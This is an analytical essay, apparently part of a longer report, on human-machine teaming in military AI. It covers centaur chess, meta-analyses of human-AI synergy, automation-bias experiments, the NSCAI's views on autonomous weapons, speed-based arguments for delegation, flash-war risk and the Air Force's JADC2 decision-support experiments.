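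Two years after the amateurs' victory, a good team could still beat a powerful machine, but not reliably. Ten years later, a chess program, or engine, won a freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. Kasparov said that same year that a centaur with the right operator could still outplay the best computers, but the results no longer gave that claim much support.

Correspondence chess is the most favorable setting left for the human in a human-machine team, because players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a veteran of the game, recalls that in 1996 engines were still too weak to matter and that its author won a tournament by a wide margin. Wide margins have since disappeared. In the 32nd world championship, which ended in October 2022, only the last-placed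 player won or lost more than two games, according to a forum user in *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. That player's defeats may mean little, since an engine rated the final positions in a couple of them as level.

All those draws are hard to interpret because when both sides have near-perfect engines, a brilliant human partner and a useless one will often get the same result. The draws don't prove that people contribute nothing, and the championship did have a winner. A direct test would match a centaur against the same engine playing alone, with the same hardware and time. Even without that test, the evidence suggests that a person now probably adds nothing to a top engine at tournament speed, though a careful player with days to think may still find an occasional win.

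Kasparov thought that matches between people and computers were interesting only from about 1994 to 2004, because the machines were too weak before then and too strong afterward. The freestyle result that Robert Work was citing in 2015 dates from 2005, at the very end of that period, when people and computers could still improve each other's play.

### Time to check

The human in a centaur team helps by checking the machine's suggestions. The person has to notice that a suggestion is doubtful, have the machine search deeper or consult a second program, and then compare the results. Each step takes time.

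In the decisive game in 2005, Cramton and Stephen had about 62 minutes left after 16 moves, slightly more than they started with, because they were still playing moves that Stephen had prepared at home. Dobrov had about 54. The game lasted 58 moves, so they could spend about a minute and three-quarters on each remaining move. Even so, they named the short time limit as their main weakness. In an earlier match they learned only minutes beforehand whom they were facing, had no time to prepare, and were soon in a position they thought was probably lost.

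More time helped people even against Hydra. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a German correspondence grandmaster, won two games and drew a third against it in a match that lasted many months.

With five seconds per move, the person has no time for this checking. They can only accept the machine's move or reject it on instinct, and if the machine is usually right, overriding it on instinct will make the team worse. Many of the military cases that Work exempted from human control leave people similarly little time. In the missile attack he imagined, a ship's crew would have half a second for each missile, and pilots in the simulated dogfights that AI programs have won had little longer for each decision.

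But much of the amateurs' advantage came from work they had done before the clock started. Commanders can do similar work before a battle, such as testing software against likely enemy tactics and deciding when it may fire. The chess evidence therefore offers some support for using human judgment to prepare for a fast battle, but very little for requiring a human to approve each shot during it.

### Better than a person, or better than the machine

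Experiments outside chess can make the comparison that freestyle tournaments left unclear. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation, in which a team beats a person working alone, from synergy, in which it beats both the person alone and the machine alone. Work's claim that the team beats either alone is a claim of synergy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. In October 2026 they repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*. For this second analysis, AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers. The two sets of studies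 hardly overlap.

| Analysis | Measurements | Team against the person alone | Team against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026, generative AI only | 1,955, of which 171 also tested the AI alone | +0.53 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap may not have widened between the analyses, because the margins of error overlap. The newer figure for synergy is also based on a small share of the studies, and the researchers checked their AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same pattern appears in two nearly separate bodies of research.

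The averages in the 2024 analysis combine two opposite results, a split that fits the history of chess. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks. In identifying bird species, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the machine. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, so someone who didn't know when to ignore the machine could make the results much worse.

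People often give a machine's advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a study in which radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions than without them. They underrated the AI and treated its opinion as independent of their own, although the two overlapped. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Yet the same people made less effort when the AI was confident. A team can therefore lose the benefit of the machine and some of the benefit of the person.

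Training might help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the experiments from the 2024 study and found that teams seemed to do better when people learned afterward whether they had been right and also saw explanations from the AI. The armed forces can provide that feedback in exercises, where the instructors know what every target was. In war, an officer may not find out what a missile hit for weeks, if ever.

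### Trusting the adviser too much and too little

Few of these experiments resemble military work, but one by Horowitz and Kahn does. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from details such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each one. In most rounds they then heard from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after hearing it.

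When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people who knew a little and 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. That seems plausible, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice from any source.

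Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured mistakes directly. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people with university experience from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9%. In only those rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and AI background. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while this difference had little effect on the comparison group.

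Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit the academy's training. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and scored 77% in practice, compared with the public's 52%. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill at the task a less likely explanation, but the study didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

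The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and had no reason to change it. The study analyzed 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 that one would expect from 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions.

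Air defense crews have trusted automation both too much and too little. In 2003 three people died in two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in automated tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and decided to fire. Having a person in the loop did not prevent the deaths in either case. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), which examines Army and Navy air defense alongside accidents with Teslas and airliners, argues that training, design and better procedures can reduce automation bias.

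### War has no fixed board

Military writers kept using the chess analogy long after engines had overtaken centaurs. RAND's *What Chess Can Teach Us About the Future of AI and War* (2020), written in response to a call for ideas from a federal commission co-chaired by Work, turned to games because there was so little other data on AI in competition. In *Weak Human, Strong Force* (2022), Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues argued that the side that best uses algorithms to support human decisions will win future wars, even if its opponent has more computing power. Kasparov shared the article approvingly.

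The best defense for advocates of human-machine teaming is that war differs from chess in ways that favor people. Chess has fixed rules and a single goal, and both players can see every piece. In war, the enemy hides and lies, new weapons change the rules, and somebody has to decide which goals are worth the losses. On this view, engines overtook centaurs because chess is unusually easy for machines, and human partners will stay useful for much longer in war.

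Hidden information alone is weak support for this. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players hide their cards and bluff, but he noted that computers were improving at poker too, and they have since beaten top professionals. Novelty is a stronger reason, because a poker program can practice on millions of hands under the same rules, while a program for fighting a war with China would have no such war to learn from. People might well be the stronger partner in a situation nobody has seen before, and the 2024 analysis found that human-machine combinations do best when the person is stronger.

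The risk of deception strengthens the case for human-machine teaming only if the person has information the machine lacks. An intelligence officer, for example, may have heard that the enemy has bought inflatable tanks. But an officer who sees only the software's picture of the battlefield will be fooled by any decoy that fools the software, and may repeat the radiologists' mistake of treating the machine's output and their own judgment as independent evidence.

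The claim about open-ended work has some experimental backing. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone when the task was to choose among fixed options, but slightly better when it was to create something, such as text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Drafting a battle plan is more like creating something, and the Air Force has begun testing AI aids for that kind of work. Deciding whether a radar return is a destroyer or a container ship is a choice between options. Human-machine teams should therefore do better at planning than at controlling weapons, although people most often demand a human in the loop for weapons control.

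People set the goals in war, and they would still do so if machines calculated better. But they can set those goals before launch, so this doesn't show that a person should approve each attack. People can also lose most of their influence while still making the final decision. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* warns of "minotaur" warfare, in which the machine picks the target and offers its operator only a few options, much as software in an Amazon warehouse assigns workers items to fetch.

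How much the lack of synergy matters depends on the alternative to teaming. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is with a person working alone. Robert Work thought that ethics ruled it out for attacks, and for anyone who agrees, the evidence is encouraging, because AI generally makes people better at their jobs. But he also expected American human-machine teams to beat rivals who automated everything, and on average such teams have not outperformed the machine alone.

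Dividing the work differently might narrow the gap. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the labor did better against both comparisons, though the researchers warn that other features of those studies might explain this. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy for their fact-checking task was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and have people decide the rest with the AI's prediction in front of them.

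None of these experiments involved a real decision to use force, and a military version of that policy would be a drastic change. Software would attack on its own whenever its confidence passed a threshold that people had set, and officers would see only the doubtful targets. Because the case for this rule would rest on accuracy, the rule would apply even when a commander had plenty of time, whereas Work had made exceptions only where people were too slow. An enemy with good decoys would try to make the software confidently misidentify targets.

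## The National Security Commission on AI and the speed arguments for wider delegation

After Robert Work left the Pentagon, he became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), where he had to consider the case for going further than human-machine teaming. Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise the government, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it.

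In a November 2019 interim report, the commissioners leaned toward more autonomy. Breaking Defense reported that they did not want debates over ethics and human control to "paralyze AI development". They also urged the United States to study "AI-enabled autonomous operations" because of its competitors' choices.

### What the commission advised in 2021

NSCAI's final report followed in March 2021. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners judged that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war if engineers design and test them properly and a human commander or operator authorizes their use.

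The commission wanted human judgment in any decision to take a life, but it did not think a person had to approve each step. It argued that once someone authorizes an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can do the rest alone and people remain accountable for the result. How often the weapon should require further human input depends on how predictable its behavior is, how serious the threat is and how much time there is. A weapon that spends hours over a city may need human input more often than one that spends as long underwater.

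The commissioners called a rule requiring human approval at every step "neither realistic nor desirable". They feared that commanders would switch to unguided weapons, which might do more damage to civilians. This is a good argument against requiring approval at every step, but a weaker one against requiring only that a person choose each target, because a force can do that with guided weapons, as it does whenever a pilot picks out a tank.

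Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners stayed closer to Work's original idea. In NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, they expected many military uses of AI to complement people and wanted a "human-centric approach" to remain the standard for the foreseeable future.

The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons. States had not agreed on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the weapons' code at short notice, which governments were unlikely to allow. Russia and China would probably break their promises, so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey international law. The evidence about Russia and China was thin. The commissioners cited Russian ground robots that had performed poorly in Syria and a Chinese drone, the Blowfish A3, whose maker advertised autonomous strikes but had not thereby proved the drone could carry them out. They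 also noted that Russia and China keep their review procedures secret, "if they exist at all", so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

Work was blunter in person in August 2019, when he called the position of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a treaty, "immoral", according to Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’: Bob Work* (2019). In his view, the campaigners would accept more dead soldiers and civilians to prevent a weapon that might never exist. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who favors a ban, replied that Work could instead propose treaty language that allowed the uses he thought beneficial.

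In January 2021 Work told a public meeting of the commission that autonomous weapons should make fewer mistakes than people do. He said it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", according to Arab News' *US commission cites 'moral imperative' to develop AI weapons* (2021). Misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, and people made most of those errors, which gives the hypothesis some support. But the figure doesn't show how a machine would have done in their place.

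The commissioners were stricter about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans can authorize a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Work had said in 2019 that a machine able to launch nuclear weapons under preset conditions alarmed him far more than any individual weapon. He also worried about software that only gives advice, such as a system in a Chinese command center that might report that the Americans were about to attack and recommend a preemptive strike.

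A month after the final report, Work published his own rules in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He wrote that only people may decide to begin a sequence of actions that could kill, but that this decision can be to activate a weapon that then finds its own targets. He called keeping a person in or on the loop "discretionary, not mandatory". In 2016 Work had said that machines could act alone only in tightly prescribed defensive operations. His 2021 principles apply to both attack and defense, though they require limits on where and for how long a weapon operates.

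### Four reasons to delegate

People who want wider delegation often say that war is becoming too fast for humans. NSCAI's *Final Report* warned in its executive summary that human operators could not keep up with cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile attacks without AI, and that facing opponents at "machine speeds" without it was "an invitation to disaster". This warning combines several problems, since a missile may arrive too soon for anyone to respond, while a swarm may contain more drones than the defenders can watch.

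| Argument | Why a machine should decide | What else might solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | The threat arrives before a person can respond | Detecting the threat earlier |
| Relative tempo | The faster side wins | Limits on both sides, or a human-machine team that wins anyway |
| Loss of communications | A jammed weapon can't ask its operator | A link that resists jamming, or a weapon that gives up when the link fails |
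| Numbers | There are too many weapons for their operators | More operators, or one decision for a whole group of targets |

Of the arguments for wider delegation, only those about reaction time and relative tempo depend on speed. A weapon whose communications are jammed would need to act alone even in a slow war, and a force with too few operators could hire more.

### Thirty seconds to impact

Work made his original exception for missile defense because of reaction time. Suppose a ship detects one missile 30 kilometers away, approaching at 1 kilometer per second. It will hit in 30 seconds, but the crew has much less time to decide because their interceptor needs time to fly. If the interceptor is equally fast and must meet the missile at least 10 kilometers from the ship, the crew must fire within 10 seconds. An alert crew might manage that if they already know what the object is.

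How the enemy makes decisions is irrelevant here, because the crew has the same 30 seconds whether a person or a machine launched the missile. Detection range, however, matters a great deal. If an aircraft spots the missile 60 kilometers from the ship, the crew has 40 seconds to decide instead of 10. Better sensors can therefore give people more time to use their judgment, as well as supply data to a machine.

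A short deadline justifies delegating a decision to a machine only if responding too late would be worse than responding by mistake. That is usually true for a ship under attack, since an interceptor fired by mistake is a small loss unless it hits a friendly aircraft.

Some writers apply the speed argument to nuclear weapons, even though a mistaken launch would be a catastrophe. *Can AI Wage War?*, a newsletter article, describes two defense experts who want machines to replace the human chain of command over nuclear defense because the time to respond to incoming warheads has shrunk to about six minutes. The commission's proposed declaration would forbid machines from authorizing that response.

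In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, partly because he thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the story in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He doubted that an automated system would have considered the wider context as Petrov did.

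Scharre also noted that the United States and Russia have invested in arsenals that should let them retaliate after a first strike. Insofar as that is true, leaders don't have to respond within six minutes. But a first strike could still destroy many of their missiles, which gives them a reason to hurry.

### Jammed weapons and forty submunitions

Work's 2021 paper describes a case in which the Pentagon faced the communications problem and decided against delegation. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets. Pentagon leaders worried that it would hit the wrong thing, especially on longer or wider searches. A data link would have let an operator help it, but would have raised the cost and created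 new vulnerabilities, and the Pentagon never fielded the weapon.

Losing the link is therefore not enough reason to let a weapon attack alone. It can abandon the mission, or the military can do without the weapon. Either choice may be too dangerous if the target is a missile launcher about to fire, but then the argument depends largely on the target's importance. A military could also drop the requirement for human approval quickly during a war. The Center for Public Integrity noted that weapons designed to wait for that approval would need only minor modifications to act without it.

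Work's example for the numbers argument is more persuasive. The CBU-105, a bomb that American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 submunitions, each of which can find and attack an armored vehicle. The submunitions strike within seconds of release, so Work calculated that approving each attack separately would take 40 operators. Reaction time is part of the problem, because if the submunitions could wait, one operator who spent five seconds on each could review all 40 in less than three and a half minutes.

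A person now selects the whole group of vehicles before releasing the bomb, which is why the Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. This works as long as the group stays together and no civilian vehicles are mixed in with it. It would be harder with a very large swarm spread over a wide area. Scharre notes that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. A swarm of 10,000 drones would have no junior officers to share the work. Hiring enough operators would also be expensive. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, Work put the average cost of an active-duty service member at well over $100,000 and rising.

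Russell's objection to autonomous weapons is a direct reply to the numbers argument. He worries less about robot tanks than about cheap swarming drones that terrorists or ruthless governments could use for mass slaughter. The need for operators limits how many drones they can use at once, and autonomy would remove that limit. His objection applies only weakly to a ship's missile defenses, and he accepts that it doesn't apply to undersea weapons or air-superiority fighters.

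### Hyperwar

The tempo argument could justify much wider delegation than the others, because it applies to attack as well as defense and to headquarters as well as weapons. It has four premises:

1. The side that observes, decides and acts faster gains an advantage in combat.
2. A machine acting alone goes through this cycle faster than a team that waits for a person.
3. The advantage of speed outweighs the harm from any worse decisions.
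4. A rival will let its machines decide alone.

If all four are true, a military that insists on human decisions will be at a disadvantage against that rival.

The 2017 article "On Hyperwar" developed an extreme version of this argument. John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, wrote it with Amir Husain, the chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition. In a later book, Husain and Allen defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. People would set broad goals, and machines would plan, act and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further input.

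Husain and Allen also explained how speed might win a battle. A small force can beat a larger one if it concentrates where the enemy can't send reinforcements in time. Machines could gather many drones, strike with them and scatter them again faster than human commanders could coordinate a response.

Husain saw a further problem for Work's strategy, which relied on the quality of American personnel. In C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017), he said the American advantage in expensive training would shrink once a weaker opponent could field software pilots that never tire. But he also thought that too little human control too soon would compromise safety, and that people should still choose whether to start a war.

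Allen and Husain make a reasonable case for the first two premises but a weaker one for the third. They point out that people get tired and make errors, but a machine that doesn't tire can still make errors, and a fast force can lose by attacking decoys or its own side. They also had a commercial interest in the subject. A biographical note to one of their articles lists Allen as a member of SparkCognition's board. By 2022 Work was chairman of the company's government business, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*.

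Work also wanted American forces to operate at a higher tempo, but he hoped to achieve it with machines that people supervised and whose decisions were "no worse" than human ones. Assuming that machines will decide that well avoids the hard part of premise 3, and it doesn't answer the question he asked in 2016 about a rival whose machines decide faster but badly.

### When a rival's choice forces one's own

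Of the four arguments, only the one about relative tempo depends on how much the rival delegates. It can therefore lead each side to give machines more authority because it fears the other will. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre called this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure.

The payoffs below are illustrative. Each cell lists the outcome's value to the United States and then its value to the rival, and *x* is the value of delegating while the other side holds back.

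| Illustrative payoffs | Rival keeps people in control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps people in control | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| United States delegates | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose *x* is 4. If the rival keeps people in control, the United States gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If the rival delegates, the United States gets 1 by delegating and 0 by holding back. The United States does better by delegating in both cases, and so does the rival. If both delegate, they get 1 each, although they would have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back won't last unless someone can detect and punish cheating, because each side gains by breaking it.

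Now suppose that *x* is 2, perhaps because unsupervised machines make serious mistakes. If the rival keeps people in control, the United States now does better to do the same. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But fear can still end it, since the United States should delegate if it is sure that the rival will. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to hold back too.

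The commissioners described automated nuclear launch as "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but they also argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others weren't building them. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would make no difference, because each country would do better to build the systems whatever the others did.

The example also suggests why the commissioners favored nuclear pledges that no one can verify, even though they rejected a weapons ban partly because no one could verify it. A country probably gains little from being the only one to automate nuclear launch, so it has little reason to cheat. The commissioners seem to have thought that cheating on conventional weapons would bring a larger advantage. They did acknowledge that leaders who trust machines more than people to carry out their orders might automate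 nuclear launch regardless of what other countries do.

If Work's centaur framing were right, the trap would disappear. Suppose an American human-machine team does well even against a fully automated rival, so that *x*, the US payoff when only the rival delegates, is 2 instead of 0. The United States should then keep people in control whatever the rival does. However, experiments on human-machine teams cast doubt on whether they would do this well.

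### Flash war and the case for slower decisions

Scharre's main reply to the tempo argument is that fast machines could start or widen a war by accident. He warned of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018), comparing it to flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and prices suddenly plunge. Suppose one side's patrol drone misreads a maneuver and fires. The other side's software treats the shot as an attack and strikes the drone's base, and the first side's software responds with missiles. The two sides are now exchanging fire because their programs followed instructions, without either government having decided to go to war.

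Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can impose a pause on two armies. Scharre also points out that a government can tell soldiers to defend themselves without starting a war, and they will usually understand what the order means. He isn't confident that an AI system would understand the consequences of its actions in the same way.

On this view, speed may win battles, but a faster force does not make a country safer. This does not answer the reaction-time argument, and Scharre accepts that ships and bases need automated defenses against missiles. It also leaves open what a country should do when its rival has already delegated. Scharre concedes that competition could push both sides into an outcome that neither wants. In the payoff example, the danger of a flash war lowers the payoff when both sides delegate. If that payoff fell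 from 1 to −1, a country whose rival had delegated would do better to remain slower than to delegate too, though a government that was losing battles might still delegate.

The comparison with financial markets is suggestive but inexact. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that war is more dangerous because markets crash even under tight regulation. But a trade takes effect almost at once, while ships and drones usually need minutes or hours to reach a target, which gives commanders some time to intervene. A flash war is most plausible in cyberspace, or where each side's missiles are already within range of the other's launchers.

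The commissioners took the risk of escalation seriously. At the January 2021 meeting, a member from Microsoft warned that pressure to build fast-reacting machines could escalate conflicts. The final report recommended talks with Russia and China, which might lead to an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The three countries could also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, so that in certain situations the systems could not escalate a conflict without a person's approval. Each country would have to install its own tripwires and trust the others to do the same. The commissioners had already explained that such trust is hard to establish because no country wants foreign inspectors reading its weapons' code.

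Other critics of the tempo argument doubt that speed is worth the loss of judgment. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article in a Marine Corps journal, answers hyperwar with the Corps' doctrine that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" and requires experience and creativity. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, in the Dakota Digital Review, warns that the pursuit of speed will make forces brittle and undermine trust. Both articles challenge premise 3, but their objections don't help a ship's crew that has 10 seconds to fire.

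*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a similar case from experience. Ray Ramos led Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He authorized his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by spotting contradictions in the reports, but that a machine should not have made the decision. He argues that a figure in a city window might be hanging laundry or aiming a gun, and that soldiers use context and behavior to tell the difference.

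In ground combat, his argument challenges the case for autonomy based on tempo. It also applies to jammed weapons and large swarms in that setting, because software doesn't get better at judging intent when a link fails or operators are scarce. It does little to weaken the reaction-time argument for missile defense, and Ramos grants that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His story is better evidence for human-machine collaboration than for human judgment alone, since the person in charge had plenty of information and still got it wrong. It also can't show that a machine would have done worse.

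Other military writers accept some autonomous weapons and ask how commanders should use them. Brennan Deveraux, in the US Army War College's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), organizes his answer around certification, authority, restriction and accountability. Such rules can help when jamming cuts contact with a weapon or when there are too many weapons to watch, because commanders can set limits in advance. They don't resolve the tempo argument, since a rival could gain speed by ignoring them.

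The commission's advice was not binding, so it gave machines no new authority. But its members and Work were willing to let an autonomous weapon select and attack targets once a person had authorized its use. Only a person could authorize a nuclear launch. In September 2022 Work told reporters that American AI could choose how to carry out a task, but that the military was staying "far away" from systems that choose their own goals. He had become more willing to delegate attacks since 2016. In his 2021 paper he justified the change mainly by arguing that guided weapons are accurate and that supervising every one is impractical, not by the need to keep up with a faster rival.

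## JADC2 and faster command decisions

Work and the commissioners argued mainly about weapons, but much of the Pentagon's effort to fight faster went into speeding up decisions at the headquarters that direct those weapons. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which the department began in 2019, is a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the armed services. If a Navy ship detected a target, an Air Force commander could then act on that information or ask the Army to fire at the target.

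Work had described something similar three years earlier, in September 2016, when he told an Air Force conference that the Pentagon needed a "learning C3I network", short for command, control, communications and intelligence. Many narrow AI programs would supply faster and better knowledge and connect "the sensor grid to the effects grid", according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016). He wanted to "buy back the time for our humans to make decisions". JADC2's early slogan, "every sensor-to-every shooter", was nearly the same idea. The department's published strategy follows his outline closely, but it doesn't mention him or the Third Offset, so his direct influence is hard to measure.

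### Two promises in one strategy

In a traditional operations center, analysts read data from several systems on separate screens and type it by hand into another system. Officials call this "swivel chair" analysis, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO traces JADC2 to a concern that most units lacked the data to find and quickly attack a large number of targets, while the services kept developing systems that could not easily share data.

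Pentagon officials compared JADC2 to the ride-hailing service Uber, according to a Congressional Research Service report republished by USNI News (2022). JADC2 would match a target with a weapon, much as Uber matches a rider with a driver. The comparison understates the difficulty, because targets, unlike riders, try to avoid being found, and a strike on the wrong target cannot be undone.

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), published in March of that year, divides command into three functions. "Sense" means collecting and combining data from every source. "Make sense" means working out what the enemy is doing and predicting what it will do next. "Act" means making a decision and sending it to the forces that will carry it out. The cycle resembles the OODA loop, and the goal was to "act inside an adversary's decision cycle".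 According to C4ISRNET (2022), General Mark Milley, then the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the effort was about "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making".

The strategy also promised to keep a human decision-maker. Machines would pull data directly from the sensors and AI would speed up the commander's decisions, but the "act" step would still combine "the human elements of decision-making" with technology. Breaking Defense described the goal as giving commanders and their staffs virtual assistants without replacing them.

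These promises are compatible as long as staff work takes up most of the time. Once software does that work in seconds, most of the remaining delay is the time a person spends thinking. The strategy partly anticipated this, stating that AI tools would create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities". For example, a senior commander might decide in advance that if a certain ship fires on an American aircraft, the local commander may sink it without asking. The strategy also called for junior commanders to act on their own when communications failed or there was no time to seek guidance.

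All of this gives authority to people. But if an officer can apply a rule as soon as an event occurs, a programmer can often write that rule into software. The published summary doesn't exclude that or specify who must approve a strike.

### From a radar return to an approved attack

Suppose a radar satellite has just recorded something that might be a hostile destroyer. The Air Force divides what happens next into separate decisions and has tested software for three of them. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an Air Force press release, defines those three. The table adds the steps before and after them.

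| Step | What software can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Combine the satellite image, radio signals and ships' reports into a single track | Choose which sources to connect and look into contradictions |
| Identification | Compare the track with known vessels and suggest "destroyer" | Accept or reject the suggestion |
| Possible actions | List what could be done to the ship, such as sinking it or jamming its radar | Write the rules of engagement that limit the list |
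| Weapon matching | Rank the aircraft, missiles or cyber tools available for each action | Add facts that the software lacks |
| Courses of action | Build a plan around each match, with routes, timing, tankers and jamming | Check that the plans would work |
| Approval | Pass on the order | Pick a plan, ask for another or decline to attack |

The later steps take a great deal of work. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team, explained that a bomber may be able to approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refueling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defenses. A program can compare hundreds of such plans, rather than the few an officer can.

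An air battle manager, the officer who directs aircraft during a fight, has no authority to order a cyberattack or use a space weapon. But Ohlund said the battle manager's job, like any good staff officer's, is to prepare the options for a general who has that authority. He wants computers to do this preparation and "present the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander".

Software therefore takes over the searching, matching and drafting, and the commander keeps the final choice, though this division is less firm than it looks in the table. According to GAO, a requirements document that the Pentagon finished in October 2024 lists twelve functions for systems under the plan, including one to generate courses of action and "select optimal courses". If software selects the best plan and an officer approves it, the software has made part of the decision.

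### The Las Vegas experiments

The Air Force's part of JADC2 is the Advanced Battle Management System (GAO, *Battle Management*, 2023). In 2025 the team responsible for the system began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers watched battle managers work through simulated combat, wrote tools for them on the spot and measured the difference the tools made.

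| Round | Task | People working alone | Results with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions against a target | Baseline | Decisions took a seventh of the time, with three times as many valid answers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, with 30 times as many options |
| DASH 3, later in 2025 | Build complete courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options valid | Under a minute, 97% valid for the best tool |

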